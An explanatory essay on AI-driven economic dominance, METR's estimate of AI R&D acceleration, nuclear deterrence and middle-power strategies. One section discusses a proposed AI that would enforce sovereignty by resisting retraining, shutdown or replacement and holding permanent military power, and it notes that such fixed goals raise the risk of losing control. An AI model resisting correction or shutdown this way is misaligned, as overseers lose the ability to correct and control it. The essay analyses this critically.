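Suppose a trading bloc's growth rate is proportional to its output. One bloc produces 60% of the world's output and starts out growing by 10% a year, while the other produces 40% and starts at 6.7%. The bigger bloc's share rises to 86% after nine years and to 98% eleven months later. The formula gives infinite output in the tenth year, so it can only describe the period before physical limits slow growth.

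The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and on this model the other three quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. To outgrow the rest, a country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share. Britain's share rose eightfold in the industrial revolution, and an eightfold rise in the ratio of American to other output, from 1:3 to 8:3, would give the United States about 70%. Losing foreign suppliers such as ASML might temporarily cut American output to a third. But if the economy were doubling every few months, output would soon recover, so a threat to withhold machines would be much weaker.

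The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, and Davidson thinks the most likely scenario is that a bloc like this outgrows authoritarian countries. Even if Ruritania belonged to the bloc, it could be left behind later, because the bloc would have set a precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson answers that a shared ideology might hold the bloc together, or that members might use AI to make binding promises, and Ruritania would have to rely on one or the other.

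Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect advanced AI to speed up growth much. Davidson's main reason for doubt is that followers can copy the leader. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, used and improved on American training techniques. A critic commenting on the LessWrong copy of the Forethought essay thinks copying would become much harder once AI does all the research inside a data centre, because no engineer could carry secrets to a rival and no human spy could get a job there. The critic thinks even a small nation with a big enough head start could outgrow everyone, unless others attacked it or cut off its trade.

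The leading state's advantage depends largely on how fast factories can multiply. Davidson has estimated that, after AI matches human workers, physical capital would double about once a year. At that speed, a six-month head start would give the leader only about 40% more factories, and followers could catch up if the burst of software progress ran out first. Davidson has since said that AI at the end of such a burst might multiply factories faster.

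A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Suppose Ruritania's economy grew tenfold while the world's grew a hundredfold. Its people would earn $300,000 each, but its share of world output would fall from about 1.3% to 0.13%, leaving its government with very little to bargain with.

### Evidence from inside one company

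The best evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Bot Mutiny's summary of the data behind this estimate, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that Anthropic's scores on a broad index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up.

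Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) interprets METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra adds that if the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

METR's report also moved the best-known forecasts. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Three months earlier, its most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the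 world's best human researchers without AI. Their methods give dates for it from February 2027 to mid-2028. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

These forecasts have changed a lot. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's dates shifted slightly earlier in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), and much earlier in November. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised that estimate to about 75%. Segal reports a slower view, in which superintelligence could arrive in three to five years if models keep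 improving predictably with scale.

Even the later dates leave middle powers little time. The joint developer that Leicht outlined would release its first frontier model in early 2029 if work began next month.

The evidence for a single country's lead is weaker. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was 1.4 times. Several American companies have models of similar quality, and the best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind them. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself. But Anthropic made METR remove most of its most informative evidence, with redactions "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Davidson thinks a leader would need this kind of secrecy, though Anthropic was protecting itself from competitors at home as well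 as abroad.

If AI progress speeds up, the same lag in months can also become a much bigger gap in ability. At today's pace, a model three months ahead handles tasks a little under twice as long as the follower's model can. If progress ran five times faster, the leader's tasks would be about 18 times as long. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive for this reason. But the leader would have to act before the follower caught up. It would have enough time to launch cyberattacks but not to build a national missile shield.

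### What nuclear weapons would protect

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that superintelligence could give one state a "strategic monopoly" on power, which would cancel nuclear deterrence and leave rivals at that state's mercy. The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025).

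Fearon argues that a state could escape nuclear retaliation in only two ways. The first is to destroy all of an enemy's weapons in one strike, which means finding every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden warhead at the same moment. That takes thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse, against an enemy who can add decoys, move launchers at random and keep command systems off any network. The second is to build a near-perfect defence, but a missile shield would not stop a bomb that agents smuggled in along drug-smuggling routes. Fearon admits that the argument fails if AI can control people's minds on a large scale. Otherwise, he thinks a nuclear-armed country stays very hard to invade however rich its enemies become, and he gives North Korea, with its tiny economy, as his example.

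Few middle powers have a nuclear deterrent. France builds its own missiles, while Britain leases its missiles from a stock it shares with the United States. Ruritania has no nuclear weapons, and Fearon expects AI to help the first state that uses it take territory from countries without them. He thinks defenders would gain more than attackers if several states had the technology.

Nuclear weapons also deter invasion better than they protect a state's freedom to make its own decisions. No French president could credibly threaten to destroy Washington because the United States had refused a chip licence or cut off access to an AI model. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls any nuclear red line against AI development "hazy and terminal". Nobody could say exactly which training run crossed it, and the only punishment would be catastrophic. France could therefore be safe from invasion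 and still become a quasi-vassal of the United States.

Deterrence also depends on what leaders believe. Karl Mueller, in the same RAND collection, points out that fear of a disarming strike could prompt an attack even if such a strike were impossible. Such an attack would defeat the no-war step in the wager even if Fearon were right about the technology.

### AI that refuses to subjugate other countries

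In a Forethought newsletter post, Davidson proposes that middle powers use their remaining leverage to demand a superintelligence that refuses to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States could still outgrow every other country. It would give up only the option of conquest, which Davidson hopes it does not much want, and in return other countries would cooperate and leave its data centres alone.

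The promise would bind only if the AI kept refusing to help break it, even if Americans tried to retrain it, switch it off, build a stronger one, change the law or bomb its data centres. Only an AI that could defeat all these attempts would be a real guarantee, so the United States would have to give it military and political power permanently. Davidson accepts that this might seem insane to Americans, and expects any real version to happen gradually. Inspecting the training run would not be enough to verify the guarantee, a task Davidson compares to predicting "who would win this civil war".

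Patell and Guest, who study how Washington could reassure its adversaries, find further problems with such guarantees. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply undo its training to refuse. Other countries would have to be sure that no secret model existed, which might mean tracking much of the computing power in the United States. Weapons the AI helped invent could still be used without it. Each version would have to refuse to help build a successor that lacked the same rule, which means making its goals hard to change. But developers want to be able to change an AI's goals in case they get them wrong, so a stronger guarantee of sovereignty could make losing control of the AI more likely.

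Patell and Guest also discuss a weaker measure, writing respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. Washington could remove the clause later, so it would be more a signal than a guarantee. Even signals that require real sacrifice prove little, because an aggressive state has more to gain than a peaceful one from reassuring others until it is strong enough to act. A signal might still be enough for a government that doubts a decisive advantage is possible. Middle powers' leverage will shrink as the United States pulls ahead, so Davidson wants them to start now by asking to see the specifications of powerful models that the American government uses and by arguing that military AI should obey international law.

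### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

A companion proposal to *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* would have middle powers form a treaty to try to stop the AI race without waiting for a superpower to join. Members would ban exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the treaty and restrict imports of AI services from them. If a country continued dangerous research, members would jointly escalate from sanctions and embargoes to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could claim a right of self-defence. Under this plan, superpowers would eventually join because each could badly weaken the other by doing so.

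The treaty would take effect once its members had 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. The EU, Canada and Australia together have about 21% of world GDP but only about 6% of the world's people. Adding India would be enough to meet the population threshold, but India has joined the US-led Pax Silica. Without India, a group such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil and Bangladesh would have to join.

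The import restrictions are a bigger obstacle. Until the United States joined, members would be cutting themselves off from American models, which is the harm they fear. Under the earlier assumptions, this would cost Ruritania $7.5 billion a year, before any American retaliation. Isolation may also fail to deter a superpower that thinks it is a year from total victory, and according to the proposal, more extreme measures would then be necessary. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could slow a race by withholding chips and chipmaking machines, but *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that the superpowers would replace these supplies within a handful of years.

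Other plans start with the superpowers. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. The middle-power treaty would borrow MIRI's rules for checking compliance. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on a plan for a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries would take perhaps a decade, instead of a single year, to approach superintelligence.

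*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that a mutual halt can be in a superpower's own interest, although sceptics say that each side would cheat. In an invented example, a government values winning the race at 100, a mutual halt at 60, and losing control of its AI or fighting a great-power war at 0. If it is sure to win and has a 0.7 chance of keeping control, racing is worth 70, so it races. If it also has only a 0.7 chance of avoiding war, racing is worth 49, so it prefers the halt.

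A state willing to stop building superintelligence would still need to know that its rival had stopped too, because stopping alone could let the rival win. Middle powers could help check. Dutch, Taiwanese and Korean companies know where much of the world's chipmaking equipment and advanced chips go, and their records would help inspectors look for secret data centres.
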